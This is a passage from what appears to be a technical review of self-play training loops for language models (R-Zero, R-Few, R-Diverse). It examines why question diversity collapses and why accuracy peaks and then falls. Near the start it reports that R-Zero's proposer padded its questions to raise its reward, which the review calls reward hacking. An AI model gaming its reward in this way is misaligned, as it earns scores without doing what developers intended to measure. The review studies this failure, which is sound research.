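The questions became harder in both systems. Yu, Liang and colleagues measured difficulty by having Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answer the questions, then counting how often Qwen3-8B-Base gave a different answer. They think R-Zero's questions became harder mainly because they became longer, while R-Few's came to need deeper reasoning. They call R-Zero's padding reward hacking, meaning raising the training score without doing what the score was meant to measure. R-Zero's reward seems to encourage padding, since irrelevant details can split the solver's answers and make questions overlap less in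 wording.

Length is a plausible explanation, but confirming it would require comparing questions of equal length. Drift could also explain some of the rise. If a question has no valid answer, Qwen's answer is unlikely to match Gemini's, and the question counts as difficult. R-Zero's main results come after only 45 solver steps, so the extreme lengthening probably begins around the point where Huang and colleagues stop training. The fall in diversity happens earlier, during a normal run.

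Longer questions are not always a bad sign. In experiments by Dineen and colleagues, ordinary R-Zero wrote shorter, simpler questions than the more varied proposer, and its questions also seem to have become too easy for its own solver. On the larger model, a figure labelled "mean difficulty" rose from 0.71 to 0.92 between the first and second rounds. Despite the label, the figure appears to be the average share of solver answers that agree, because Dineen and colleagues compare it with the 0.7 limit above which the loop discards a question as too easy.

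This result can be consistent with the rising difficulty that Yu, Liang and colleagues found. They checked a fixed model's answers against outside answers, whereas agreement measures only how often the current solver's answers match one another, which can increase even when those answers are wrong.

### Different words, same skill

R-Zero penalises repetition only in wording and only within a batch, so its proposer can avoid the penalty by rewording a question or by reusing one from an earlier round. Li and colleagues call the result a "diversity illusion". As they trained R-Zero, the penalty fell, but the questions became more similar in the skills they required, both within each round and across rounds.

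Some of their examples are almost exact copies. Three questions ask for the number of arrangements of "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels adjacent, and differ only in phrases such as "How many ways". In another group, one question asks for the smallest *n* such that *n*, *n* + 1 and *n* + 2 are divisible by 3, 4 and 5 respectively, and the next asks the same with 5, 7 and 11. These questions give a solver more practice but teach it no new method.

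Li and colleagues' system, R-Diverse, compares the skills that questions require. A code-writing model turns each question into a short Python program that would solve it, which leaves out the story and takes the numbers as inputs. A puzzle about 35 heads and 94 legs among chickens and rabbits becomes a program that solves two equations with two unknowns, and a puzzle about the wheels of cars and motorcycles becomes nearly the same program. Another model converts each program into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The similarity of two questions is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction.

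R-Diverse also remembers earlier rounds. It stores the embedding of every past question that passed the difficulty filter, then gives each new question a penalty:

penalty = ½ max(0, highest similarity − 0.5) + ½ max(0, average similarity − 0.25)

A high maximum similarity means a question is nearly a copy of one earlier question, while a high average means it comes from a well-covered area, even if it isn't very close to any single example. For instance, a new question with a similarity of 0.9 to its closest match and 0.45 on average gets a penalty of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The reward for difficulty is at most 0.5 in this system, so the penalty cancels more than half of the maximum reward. R-Diverse also takes 30% of the solver's training set from earlier rounds to keep the solver from forgetting old skills.

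Li and colleagues tested whether this reduced repetition by having GPT-4o compare each new question with the three earlier ones whose embeddings were closest. The share it labelled as repeats rose from 71% to 84% in R-Zero but fell from 59% to 53% in R-Diverse. These percentages are probably too high, because GPT-4o was instructed to choose "duplicate" when in doubt and to count any two questions that use the same technique as duplicates. The comparison may also favour R-Diverse somewhat, because R-Diverse had trained its proposer to keep those embeddings apart, so the three questions shown to GPT-4o may not have been the most similar ones.

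R-Diverse also raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average accuracy on seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to 52.6 over five rounds, with a gain in every round. R-Zero peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth. R-Diverse reached 49.6 without its memory of earlier questions and 50.5 without the comparison of skills. Noise in the scores makes it hard to tell which part matters more. R-Diverse's score on the 2025 AIME alone ranged from 2.2 to 16.0 between rounds, enough to move the seven-test average by 2 points.

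### A case where training seemed to add variety

Chen and colleagues found more variety in the arithmetic questions the model wrote during training than in those it wrote beforehand, which seems to contradict the evidence of collapse. But some of the extra variety may come from a change in how many questions the model wrote at a time, which was 16 before training (over 400 separate calls) and one during training.

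Chen and colleagues' untrained proposer, which also wrote one question at a time, would be a better comparison. The solver did almost as well at multiplication with the untrained proposer as with the trained one, so any variety that training added made little difference to the result.

The starting point may also affect whether a proposer's questions become more or less varied. The arithmetic proposer began with simple sums of three numbers, so almost any change would widen its range. R-Zero's proposer began with a prompt that covered all of competition mathematics, so it had much more variety to lose.

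### Repeated random numbers

Some of the diversity loss in self-training experiments may come from the software that runs the model. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) studied a simpler loop with no proposer, solver or reward. A model wrote continuations of 4,200 openings from Wikipedia paragraphs, and a filter kept 2,100 of them. Liu and Han then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on those texts and had it write the next generation.

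Researchers can fix the random seed used to choose a model's words to make an experiment repeatable. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, can apply one seed to a whole batch. Every text in the batch then gets the same random draws at the same position, so the words those draws favour appear in many unrelated texts. Fine-tuning on these texts makes the words more likely. If the next generation uses the same seed, the same draws favour them again.

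In one run, the phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" appeared in 2 of 800 texts before training. It appeared in 16 after one generation, 577 after two and all 800 after three.

Liu and Han tried four ways of setting the seeds. The table gives the ratio of different four-word sequences to all four-word sequences after three generations. All the runs started at 0.98 or higher.

| Random seeds | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
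|---|---|---|
| One for the batch, reused every generation | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| One for the batch, changed every generation | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| One per text, reused every generation | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| One per text, changed every generation | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The rapid loss occurred only when the texts shared a seed and the next generation reused it. Separate seeds prevented it in all seven models that had lost diversity quickly. But some of the damage was permanent. After training with the reused seed, a model wrote new texts with separate seeds, and 46% of them still contained the phrase that had filled every text before.

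R-Zero-style loops could be vulnerable to this problem, although Liu and Han did not test a proposer-solver loop and checked only one published pipeline for it. These loops sample at a temperature of 1.0, the setting at which Liu and Han found the rapid loss. Temperature controls how random the word choices are, and at 0.7 reusing the random seed made no difference. R-Zero's proposer also gets the same prompt every time, so if the random draws were identical too, every question in a batch would be the same.

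If R-Zero did reuse its seeds in this way, the comparison between R-Zero and R-Few would be misleading. R-Few varies the human examples in the proposer's prompt, so it would produce different questions even with a shared seed. Some of the apparent benefit of human examples would then come from varying the prompt.

But reused seeds probably don't explain all of R-Zero's collapse. They produce repeated phrases, whereas Li and colleagues found questions that relied on the same skills but were worded differently. Dineen and colleagues also found that R-Zero's word-overlap score stayed flat while the variety of meanings stopped growing after the second round. Reused seeds might explain the early fall in two-word diversity that Yu, Liang and colleagues measured. Rerunning R-Zero with a separate seed for each question would be an easy way to check.

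### Which measures can be trusted?

Word-based scores detect copied questions and stock phrases well, as long as the texts are of similar length, but they don't measure whether the content is varied or makes sense. When Liu and Han gave each text its own seed, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B still became incoherent, and by the third generation 93% of its texts contained long runs of symbols. Its four-word score stayed close to 1 because the nonsense differed from text to text.

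Varied wording can hide a loss of variety in meaning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that in ordinary post-training, too, models' answers became more alike in meaning while their vocabulary stayed as varied or became more so. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) found more variety in 300 self-made optimisation problems than in 300 from an existing dataset, but it compared their words, so the problems could still require a narrow range of methods.

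Measures based on meaning are better at detecting a loss of topics. Examples include Mishra's clusters and the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different items in a set. Their results depend on the embedding model and on what researchers count. In Dineen and colleagues' study, the Vendi score revealed R-Zero's stagnation, but the novelty rate, which counts questions that differ enough in meaning from all earlier ones, did not.

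Judging a system by a measure it was trained to improve is also risky. Mishra acknowledges this problem for a system that rewards its proposer for writing questions in neglected clusters. R-Zero's fall from 89 clusters to 65 is more convincing, because its training never used the clusters.

In mathematics, Li and colleagues' comparison of programs probably comes closest to measuring what the solver practises. It works less well in subjects where a solution is hard to write as code. It is also no use for detecting drift, because Li and colleagues instruct the code-writing model to guess the intended meaning of a flawed question. In one of their examples, a mayor gives each of 20 houses a unique colour from a palette of 10. This is impossible, but they treat it as an ordinary colouring problem.

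Measuring drift requires an outside check of both the question and the answer. A stronger model can do this at scale, but it also makes mistakes, so it would help to have people check a sample.

A developer needs questions that are correct, varied and suitably difficult, so it makes sense to filter for correctness and difficulty before measuring variety. In Dineen and colleagues' last round, the larger model under ordinary R-Zero wrote about 8,000 questions, but only 163 (about 2%) had a correct answer and were in the target range of difficulty.

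## Why does accuracy peak and then fall?

R-Zero's solver, which trains on repetitive questions and wrong answers, eventually gets worse rather than just levelling off. Huang and colleagues ran the loop on models of several sizes. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached its best mathematics score after one round and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds and dropped sharply in the fourth. Every model eventually declined, though larger ones did so later.

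### How much do wrong labels explain?

The obvious explanation is that the vote becomes less reliable as the questions get harder. To check, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 200 questions from each of the first three rounds. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, 79% of the pseudo-labels were right in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The questions did get harder, as the solver from the first round agreed with GPT-4o on 59% of the first-round questions but only 47% of the third-round ones.

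A separate test, with 500 questions and Google's Gemini as the judge, gave lower figures for the same base model: 71.0% in the first round, 56.2% in the second, 48.8% in the third and 42.2% in the fourth. The two tests differ by 8 points in the first round and 14 in the third, so the exact level is uncertain, but both show a steady fall.

In the Gemini test, label accuracy fell similarly for all three model sizes, from about 70% to about 44%, even though the models peaked at different times. Labels were 70.6% accurate at the 0.6-billion-parameter model's best checkpoint, but 48.8% accurate at the 4-billion-parameter model's. Huang and colleagues conclude that no single level of label noise triggers the decline, and that noise is probably not its main cause.

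This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because it uses the labels from each model's best round instead of the round in which accuracy fell. If each model trained on the labels listed for that round, the small model got worse after training on labels that were 53.4% accurate, while the larger one still improved slightly with labels that were 48.8% accurate. The conclusion still holds, but the gap in label accuracy is about 5 points instead of 22.

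The one-model version of R-Zero, which peaked after a single round, fits the label-noise explanation better. These are the mathematics averages for Qwen3-4B-Base, with label accuracy as judged by Gemini:

| Round | Two models: score | Two models: correct labels | One model: score | One model: correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.06 | 71.0% | 47.31 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 56.2% | 46.95 | 46.6% |
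| 3 | 49.12 | 48.8% | 45.57 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.52 | 42.2% | 43.89 | 33.8% |

In both versions, the score rose in every round with at least 48.8% correct labels and fell in every round with 46.6% or fewer. For this base model, a threshold just under half would fit all eight rounds. But eight rounds are not many, and one of the falls is only 0.36 points. Label accuracy and question variety also fall together, so the table can't separate their effects. Label noise probably contributes to the decline, but it doesn't explain why the smallest model peaked so early.

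### What can a closed loop learn from itself?

Even with perfect labels, there may be a limit to what a model can learn from its own output. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, derive one from information theory. Let X be the ability that the model is supposed to acquire, and let P be the model's weights. In each round, the weights generate the training data, and the old weights and the data together determine the new weights. If nothing else about X enters the loop, a standard theorem called the data-processing inequality gives:

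information about X in the new weights ≤ information about X in the old weights

Each round can preserve or lose information that the weights contain about X, but cannot add any. This limit applies only to a fully closed loop, because a document, an answer key or another outside check can add information that the weights did not contain.

R-Zero's models do improve at first, even though this seems to prove that R-Zero can't work. They can improve because information, as Claude Shannon defined it in 1948, doesn't account for the effort needed to use it. For example, the number 8,633 provides all the Shannon information about its two prime factors, 89 and 97, because no other pair of primes has that product. But someone with five seconds to name the factors would still benefit from being told them. A language model also has limited computation for each answer, so a loop can help by doing lengthy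 computation during training and storing the results in the weights, where the model can use them quickly.

### Sharpening what the model already knows

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) describes one way this can happen, which it calls sharpening. Training moves a model towards the responses it already rates most highly. The rating might be the model's judgement of its own work or the probability it assigns to a complete response.

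A model writes one token at a time, so it doesn't always give its most probable response. Suppose it starts with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, it chooses evenly between two continuations, so each complete response has a probability of 30%. After B, it chooses one continuation 90% of the time, so that response has a probability of 36%. The most probable response starts with B, but a model that always picks the most likely next token will start with A. Calculating the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response can take an impractical amount of computation.

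Huang, Block and colleagues tested this with seven models on six tasks. They drew up to 50 responses to each question and kept the one to which the model gave the highest probability. This often beat picking the most likely token at each step. Training some of the models on the selected responses let them give better answers without drawing up to 50 responses each time.

The method needs the base model to produce good responses often enough for sampling to find them. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 50 samples will usually contain no solution. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that this limit applies to training on selected responses, and that reinforcement learning can sometimes get around it by exploring unusual responses.

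R-Zero's vote has a similar effect, since it rewards whatever answer the solver already gives most often. This can raise average accuracy while removing correct answers. Suppose a model gets one question right 60% of the time. It gets a second question right 30% of the time but gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time. Its average accuracy is 45%, and with eight attempts per question, it would find the right answer at least once about 97% of the time. If training fully reinforces the majority answer, the model will always get the first question right and the second one wrong. Its average accuracy rises to 50%, but its success rate with eight attempts falls to 50%.

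Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, found a similar pattern in repeated rounds of post-training. The models became more accurate on a single attempt, but their outputs became less varied and they did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem. A developer who tracks only single-attempt accuracy could therefore miss these declines.

### When self-checking stops helping

Sharpening works only while a model can distinguish its better answers from its worse ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this ability with the generation-verification gap:

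gap = accuracy after the model filters its own answers − accuracy before filtering

Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 50 are right. It then checks them and keeps 60, of which 36 are right. Accuracy is 50% across all the answers and 60% across the kept ones, so the gap is 10 points. If the model kept answers at random, the gap would be about zero.

Three conditions have to hold for the model to improve. Its answers must vary in quality, its checking must be informative, and training must reproduce the filtered answers faithfully. The last two give a lower limit on what each round achieves:

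change in accuracy ≥ gap − error introduced by training

Some training error does little harm when the gap is large, but once the gap reaches zero, the formula no longer guarantees any improvement and allows a loss in every round. This could explain the decline, although the formula does not show that a loss must occur.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from several families of open models. On mathematics problems, the gap was zero or negative for the smallest models, including two with about half a billion parameters, under nearly all methods of checking. This fits the early peak of R-Zero's 0.6-billion-parameter model. One version of the gap, adjusted for how much a model can still improve, grew steadily with pretraining compute.

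Within a handful of rounds of self-improvement, the gap fell to almost zero and the effective variety of the models' answers declined. The speed did not depend on model size. Larger models did last longer in R-Zero, but those results show when accuracy starts to fall, whereas a closing gap marks the point at which self-checking stops helping. R-Zero's proposer also keeps supplying new questions, which a larger model may be able to keep using for longer.

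### Learnable information

If Shannon's measure ignores limits on computation, a useful alternative would count only what a particular model can learn. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, presented at ICML, another major machine-learning conference, adopt a recent measure that tries to do this. It starts from the shortest way to describe a dataset:

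total description length = length of a model of the patterns + length of whatever the model can't predict

Data contains learnable information, also called epiplexity, and information that looks like noise to a model with limited size and computation. A page of sevens has very little of either, because the pattern is trivial and leaves nothing unpredictable. A page of random digits has almost no learnable information but a lot of noise. A page of worked equations could have plenty of learnable information if the model is capable enough to find the patterns.

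Liu, Qi and colleagues estimate it by training a model on the data and comparing how well the model predicts each token when it first sees the token and after training. A token that takes 3 bits to encode at first and 1 bit after training adds 2 bits to the total. They use the total from the pass through the data that gives the shortest overall description, and estimate the noise from some held-out data.

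In their first experiment, three proposer models wrote Absolute Zero's coding tasks, and Qwen2.5 solvers with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters trained on them. Stronger proposers wrote tasks with more learnable information. Induction tasks, in which the solver has to write the program, contained far more of it than the other two kinds. As the solver got larger, the estimated amount of learnable information first rose and then fell, perhaps because the largest models memorised the data instead of learning patterns. The amount of learnable information in a dataset therefore depends on the solver, and a proposer that suits one solver may not suit another.

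In the second experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model went through nine rounds of Absolute Zero training. The solver's average reward on abduction tasks, in which it has to find an input, rose from 0.15 to 0.94. Learnable information did not rise with the reward. On abduction tasks, it was about 49,000 bits in five of the nine rounds and between 162,000 and 184,000 in the other four. On induction tasks, it alternated between about 76,000 and about 465,000 bits. Liu, Qi and colleagues take this as evidence that rewards can rise in a loop without the data becoming more instructive.

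These jumps look suspicious, because the estimates cluster around two values with nothing in between. The estimation method may be the cause, since a slight change in the data could change which pass gives the shortest description, and the estimate would then jump even if the tasks were much the same. The experiment also has no test scores to compare with the estimates, so it can't show that a lack of learnable information makes accuracy fall.

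Liu, Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is new, that few others have validated it, and that learnable information isn't always useful for the task. In their theory, a model of fixed size can absorb only so much structure, which would explain why larger models should last longer before accuracy falls. But the experiments give only weak support for the claim in the paper's title.

### Measuring what each round adds

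Wang, Li and colleagues use a simpler measure, which compares each round's data with the data from the round before. They call it learnable information gain and write it as C_t, where *t* is the number of the round. First, they train a fresh copy of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, on the previous round's questions and answers. They then measure how hard this small model finds it to predict the text from each round:

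C_t = average difficulty of round *t* − average difficulty of round *t* − 1

The difficulty of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the small model gave it. If the average token difficulty is 1.2 for the old text and 1.5 for the new text, C_t is the difference, 0.3, which suggests that the new round contains patterns the old one lacked. If the new round mostly repeats the old patterns, C_t is close to zero.

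If the small model captured the previous round perfectly, C_t would have an exact interpretation:

C_t = KL divergence of the new round from the old one + change in entropy

Entropy measures how varied the data are. Suppose one round is half algebra and half geometry, and the next is 90% algebra. If we count only topic, the KL divergence is 0.53 bits, but entropy falls by the same amount, so C_t is zero. A value of zero can therefore mean that the data have stopped changing or that they are narrowing, and either would be a good reason to consider stopping.

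A high value of C_t is harder to interpret, because C_t measures how unfamiliar the text is, not whether it is correct or useful. A round of garbled questions could be very hard for the small model to predict and would then count as a gain. Wang, Li and colleagues did check whether text length or formatting affected the result, and the warning still came in the same round after they corrected for both.

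Their main demonstration is a 15-round run with Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH, a collection of competition problems. C_t reached zero in round 3, and accuracy peaked in round 4. At five points in the run, they sampled eight solutions to each of 500 held-out problems:

| Round | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in eight | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
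| 3 (C_t reaches zero) | 42.3% | 74.6% | 2.74 |
| 4 (accuracy peaks) | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

Wang, Li and colleagues think that once C_t reaches zero, the model is mostly training on responses it was already likely to produce. Each round then makes those responses even more likely and suppresses less common correct solutions. The last column fits this explanation, since the number of different correct solutions fell by almost half after the peak.

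But narrowing alone should affect the eight-attempt score more than the one-attempt score, as in the example of the two questions. Instead, one-attempt accuracy fell by a third and eight-attempt success by about a quarter. The model seems to have lost common correct solutions as well as rare ones, so narrowing was probably not the only problem.

The paper introduces the run as R-Zero, but an appendix identifies it as a plain loop the researchers built themselves. The loop checks answers against the true ones, so wrong pseudo-labels can't explain this decline. However, it is unclear how much of the run was self-play, because a question the model invented would not have a true answer in the dataset.

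Wang, Li and colleagues date the start of the decline to round 9, which would give six rounds of warning, but in round 8 accuracy was already almost 5 points below its peak. That peak, 43%, is far below the 68% they report for the untrained model on a standard set of MATH problems. Stricter answer matching may account for much of the difference, but it is hard to tell how much the loop ever improved the model.

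The pattern recurred in other settings. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy peaked at 45.2% in round 5 and fell to 37.8% by round 15. On Python programming problems, the Qwen model's accuracy peaked at 59.1% in round 6 and fell to 51.7%. In both cases, C_t dropped below the warning level one round before the peak.

### Knowing when to stop

C_t needs no labelled questions, so a developer of a data-free loop could use it to decide when to stop. Wang, Li and colleagues propose stopping when C_t stays below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row. They tried this on 15-round runs of six methods: their plain loop, R-Zero, Absolute Zero, R-Diverse and two older forms of self-training. These are the average MATH scores of the checkpoints that each rule would choose:

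| Rule | Average accuracy | Average round chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Continue to round 15 | 39.01 | 15.0 |
| Stop when C_t stays low | 46.32 | 6.3 |
| Stop when accuracy on labelled questions stops rising | 47.01 | 7.7 |
| Choose the best test score in hindsight | 47.15 | 7.7 |

Most of the benefit comes from stopping at roughly the right time. Labelled questions work slightly better than C_t, so they are the better choice for a developer who has a few hundred reliable ones. C_t is most useful when the developer has none. It adds only about 2% to the computation for an 8-billion-parameter model, because the small model takes little compute to train.

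Stopping after a fixed number of rounds would be a poor substitute, because the timing of the peak evidently depends on details of the implementation. In these runs, R-Zero peaked at 48.7 in round 9 and ended at 44.3, whereas Huang and colleagues saw their 4-billion-parameter model peak in round 3. C_t can also give a late warning if the task changes. When a run switched from mathematics to programming, the warning from a small model trained on the old mathematics data came two rounds after the peak. Retraining that model on the first round of programming data fixed the problem.

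Wang, Li and colleagues also built a complete system, ATRI, which uses the same idea within each round. It gives more weight to questions and answers that the small model finds harder to predict than the previous round's average, and no weight to the rest. They tested the two parts separately on Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Version | Average over seven mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 50.18 |
| Weighting only | 51.27 |
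| Stopping rule only | 52.49 |
| Both | 53.55 |

The stopping rule adds about 2.3 points and the weighting about 1.1, whether or not the other is present. But ATRI with neither part still scores higher than the 48.9 that the same paper reports for R-Zero, even though ATRI uses R-Zero's rewards. So over a quarter of ATRI's lead comes from some other difference between the two systems. Adding outside problems after the loop had stalled raised the score by a further 2.1 points.

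### Decline with real tests and human problems

All these explanations involve a model that learns from its own data. But in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) found a rise and fall without self-made questions or pseudo-labels. The model practised on a fixed collection of programming problems, and a grader ran its code to check each answer. In a single run with Qwen-2.5-7B, the success rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200.

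Lin attributes this to over-optimisation. Training first strengthens useful habits that the model already has, but further training narrows it to a few brittle patterns, and it loses some of its broader programming ability. A new 20-step run reached a final success rate of 81% when started from the step-50 model but 0% when started from the step-150 model, so the damage was not temporary.

The usual penalty for moving too far from a reference copy did not help. In three consecutive 50-step runs, the model with a strong penalty finished at 7%, 10% and 8% accuracy. Without a penalty, it finished at 6%, 75% and 22%. Lin suggests that the penalty kept each new run close to the damaged model left by the previous one.

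Most of these experiments used REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO. To test whether the algorithm caused the drop, Lin ran chains of ten 20-step runs with each. The average drop from a run's peak to its end was similar, at 17.6 points with REINFORCE and 16.5 with GRPO. GRPO finished the chain with a higher success rate, 20.7% compared with 11.8%, mainly because it kept more of its progress from one run to the next, but this was still below the untrained model's 25%.

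Part of the 17-point drop may be noise, because the highest of 20 noisy scores will usually be above the last one even if the model's ability hasn't changed. None of the short runs with the 7-billion-parameter model fell by more than 50 points, so the near-total collapse in the 200-step run may not be typical. Lin limits the claim to this kind of programming task and mainly to Qwen-2.5 models. One short run on a Gemma model showed the same rise and fall.

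Over-optimisation could explain some of R-Zero's decline. R-Zero's larger model peaked after 45 solver steps, and Lin's model peaked after about 50 at the same learning rate. That may be a coincidence, since the tasks and algorithms differ. Step count can't be the whole explanation, because R-Diverse kept improving through all five rounds with the same base model as R-Zero but more varied questions. Repetitive questions therefore probably make accuracy peak earlier.

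Accuracy may also fall because the model memorises its training data. In *Superficial Self-Improved Reasoners Benefit from Model Merging*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues found that self-improvement raised accuracy on familiar kinds of problem but weakened reasoning on unfamiliar ones, and that training changed the layers most important for reasoning less than it changed other layers. This pattern doesn't match R-Zero's results up to its peak, where training on mathematics also improved general reasoning. Memorisation could still contribute to the later decline, but Huang and colleagues do not report general reasoning scores after the decline began.

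The evidence fits several causes better than one. A model may run out of useful material, which would explain the plateau, while wrong labels, narrower questions and over-optimisation push accuracy down if training continues. Human examples could plausibly help with the labels and the questions, but they may do less about over-optimisation, since the model in Lin's experiments still declined when it trained on problems from existing public datasets. A developer who adds a seed set would still need a way to detect the peak.

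## How does a small set of human examples enter the loop, and what does it add?

R-Few, released in December 2025, adds human examples to R-Zero. Yu, Liang and colleagues built it on R-Zero's code and kept the alternating proposer and solver, the vote and most of the reward. They put the human examples, called anchors, in the proposer's prompt and also trained the solver on them. With about 11,600 anchors, R-Few scored higher than R-Zero on every test in their comparison. But it also differs from R-Zero in other ways, so the human examples may not account for the whole gain.

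### Anchors in the proposer's prompt

For each question, the loop puts between zero and five randomly chosen anchors in the proposer's prompt. The prompt calls for a new reasoning problem from any high-school or university subject, hard enough that fewer than 30% of college students could solve it. It also encourages the proposer to brainstorm freely beyond the examples.

Yu, Liang and colleagues say that R-Few reduces to R-Zero's data-free setting when the proposer's prompt contains no human examples. They include this case so that the proposer can still explore. If every number of examples from zero to five is equally likely, one prompt in six has none. But only the prompt is data-free, because the proposer's weights still reflect its training with human examples, and so do those of the solver that determines its reward.

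The formula for the proposer's reward is nearly the same as R-Zero's. Directly below it, the paper describes another term, Align, which would compare the embedding of a new question with those of the anchors and reward the proposer for staying close to human data. But Align appears in neither the formula nor the step-by-step algorithm.

The omission matters because Align would reward the proposer for writing questions that resemble the human ones. Without it, the anchors influence the proposer only through the prompt, and the proposer could learn to ignore them without losing reward. Anyone who wants to reproduce R-Few has to guess which version produced the results.

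Because the prompts were longer, the base model also sometimes failed to follow its instructions. Yu, Liang and colleagues therefore gave the proposer a short warm-up of supervised fine-tuning to teach it the required format. They don't say what data they used.

### Anchors in the solver's training

The solver's training set combines the proposer's questions with the anchors. The solver answers each question eight times, and the loop keeps questions with a pass rate between 0.3 and 0.7, meaning three, four or five correct answers. The text calls these limits quantiles, which would keep the middle 40% of questions however hard they were, but the formula applies the limits to the pass rate itself. Anchors must pass the same filter, so the solver probably trains on only some of them in each cycle.

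Anchors that pass get extra weight:

solver's reward = *w*₁ × (1 if the answer matches the pseudo-label) + 2*w*₂ × (1 if it matches the human answer)

The second part applies only to anchors, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are further weights. Yu, Liang and colleagues say that the extra weight keeps the solver from forgetting the scarce human examples. But the weight may have less effect than this suggests, because GRPO divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation, so doubling all of them leaves the advantages unchanged.

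The extra weight does matter when the vote is wrong. Suppose the human answer to an anchor is 48, and the solver answers 36 four times, 48 three times and 40 once. If *w*₁ and *w*₂ are both 1, the reward is 1 for 36, 2 for 48 and 0 for 40. The advantages are then −0.38 for 36, +1.13 for 48 and −1.89 for 40, so training favours the right answer, whereas the vote alone would have favoured 36. The proposer's own questions have no human answers, so their labels still depend entirely on the vote.

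The proposer trains for five steps and the solver for ten, and this cycle repeats ten times. The solver's training accuracy falls sharply at the start of each cycle, when it first receives the proposer's new questions.

### How much R-Few gained

Yu, Liang and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models on five mathematics tests and four tests of general reasoning. These are the averages over all nine:

| System | Human examples | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
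|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | none | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | none | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few | about 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

R-Few beat R-Zero by 2.5 points on the smaller model and 3.0 on the larger. The 3.0 points is the difference across all nine tests, although the paper's abstract describes it as a gain in mathematics, where the difference is 3.4. More than half of the lead on the larger model comes from two tests: the AMC, a high-school mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions.

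The comparison with General-Reasoner is more surprising. The two systems are about equal on the larger model, which is a good result for R-Few because it used a twentieth of the human data. R-Few's average is 0.7 points higher, but this lead comes entirely from the AMC, where R-Few scored 72.3 and General-Reasoner 64.8. Without that test, R-Few averages 54.8 and General-Reasoner 54.9.

On the smaller model, General-Reasoner was 3.6 points ahead. Yu, Liang and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of human examples and write better questions, but R-Few gained less on the larger model (6.8 points) than on the smaller one (8.8). It caught up because General-Reasoner's gain fell much further, from 12.4 points to 6.1. The paper doesn't give the source of General-Reasoner's scores, so a difference in testing could account for R-Few's 0.7-point lead on the larger model.

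### Was R-Zero a fair baseline?

Yu, Liang and colleagues ran R-Zero from its public code. The proposer prompt in that code, which Dineen and colleagues print, is only for generating competition mathematics, which fits Huang and colleagues' decision to restrict R-Zero to mathematics. Yu, Liang and colleagues do not mention changing the prompt. If they kept it, R-Zero trained only on mathematics while R-Few trained on every subject, and four of the nine tests cover subjects such as physics, biology and law.

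R-Few's prompt probably doesn't explain all of its lead over R-Zero. When Huang and colleagues let R-Zero's proposer write questions of any kind, the larger model improved only slightly in mathematics, where R-Few's lead is biggest. Still, running R-Zero with R-Few's prompt and no examples would have been an easy way to test this.

The R-Zero scores are also lower than the ones Huang and colleagues published. The two papers share five mathematics tests, which give these averages:

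| Model and system | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B: R-Zero, original paper | 56.2 | 65.3 | 9.1 |
| 4B: R-Zero, rerun for R-Few | 53.1 | 61.1 | 8.0 |
| 4B: R-Few | 53.1 | 63.8 | 10.7 |
| 8B: R-Zero, original paper | 62.8 | 69.5 | 6.7 |
| 8B: R-Zero, rerun for R-Few | 63.3 | 67.6 | 4.3 |
| 8B: R-Few | 63.3 | 71.0 | 7.7 |

On the smaller model, R-Few's final score is below the one Huang and colleagues reported for R-Zero, which uses no human examples. The two groups measured different scores for the same untrained models, so comparing gains is safer. R-Few's lead in mathematics is 2.7 points on the smaller model and 3.4 on the larger against the rerun, but only 1.6 and 1.0 against the original results.

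The starting scores affect even the gains. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored 87.8 in the original R-Zero paper and 72.6 in the R-Few paper, which left R-Few far more room to improve. Excluding GSM8K, the original R-Zero gained more than R-Few on the smaller model (10.3 points versus 8.4) and less on the larger one (7.1 versus 9.0).

R-Zero's accuracy peaks and then falls, so the comparison could also depend on which checkpoint Yu, Liang and colleagues scored, which they don't report. R-Few is probably better than R-Zero on the larger model, but it's uncertain by how much, and it may not be much better on the smaller model.

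### Which parts of R-Few matter?

Yu, Liang and colleagues removed three parts, one at a time, from the 8-billion-parameter version of R-Few with 11,600 anchors. The last row shows their R-Zero scores for comparison.

| Version | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Full R-Few | 71.0 | 38.9 |
| Proposer never trains | 68.0 | 37.4 |
| No warm-up for the proposer | 69.1 | 37.9 |
| No selection by difficulty | 69.1 | 38.1 |
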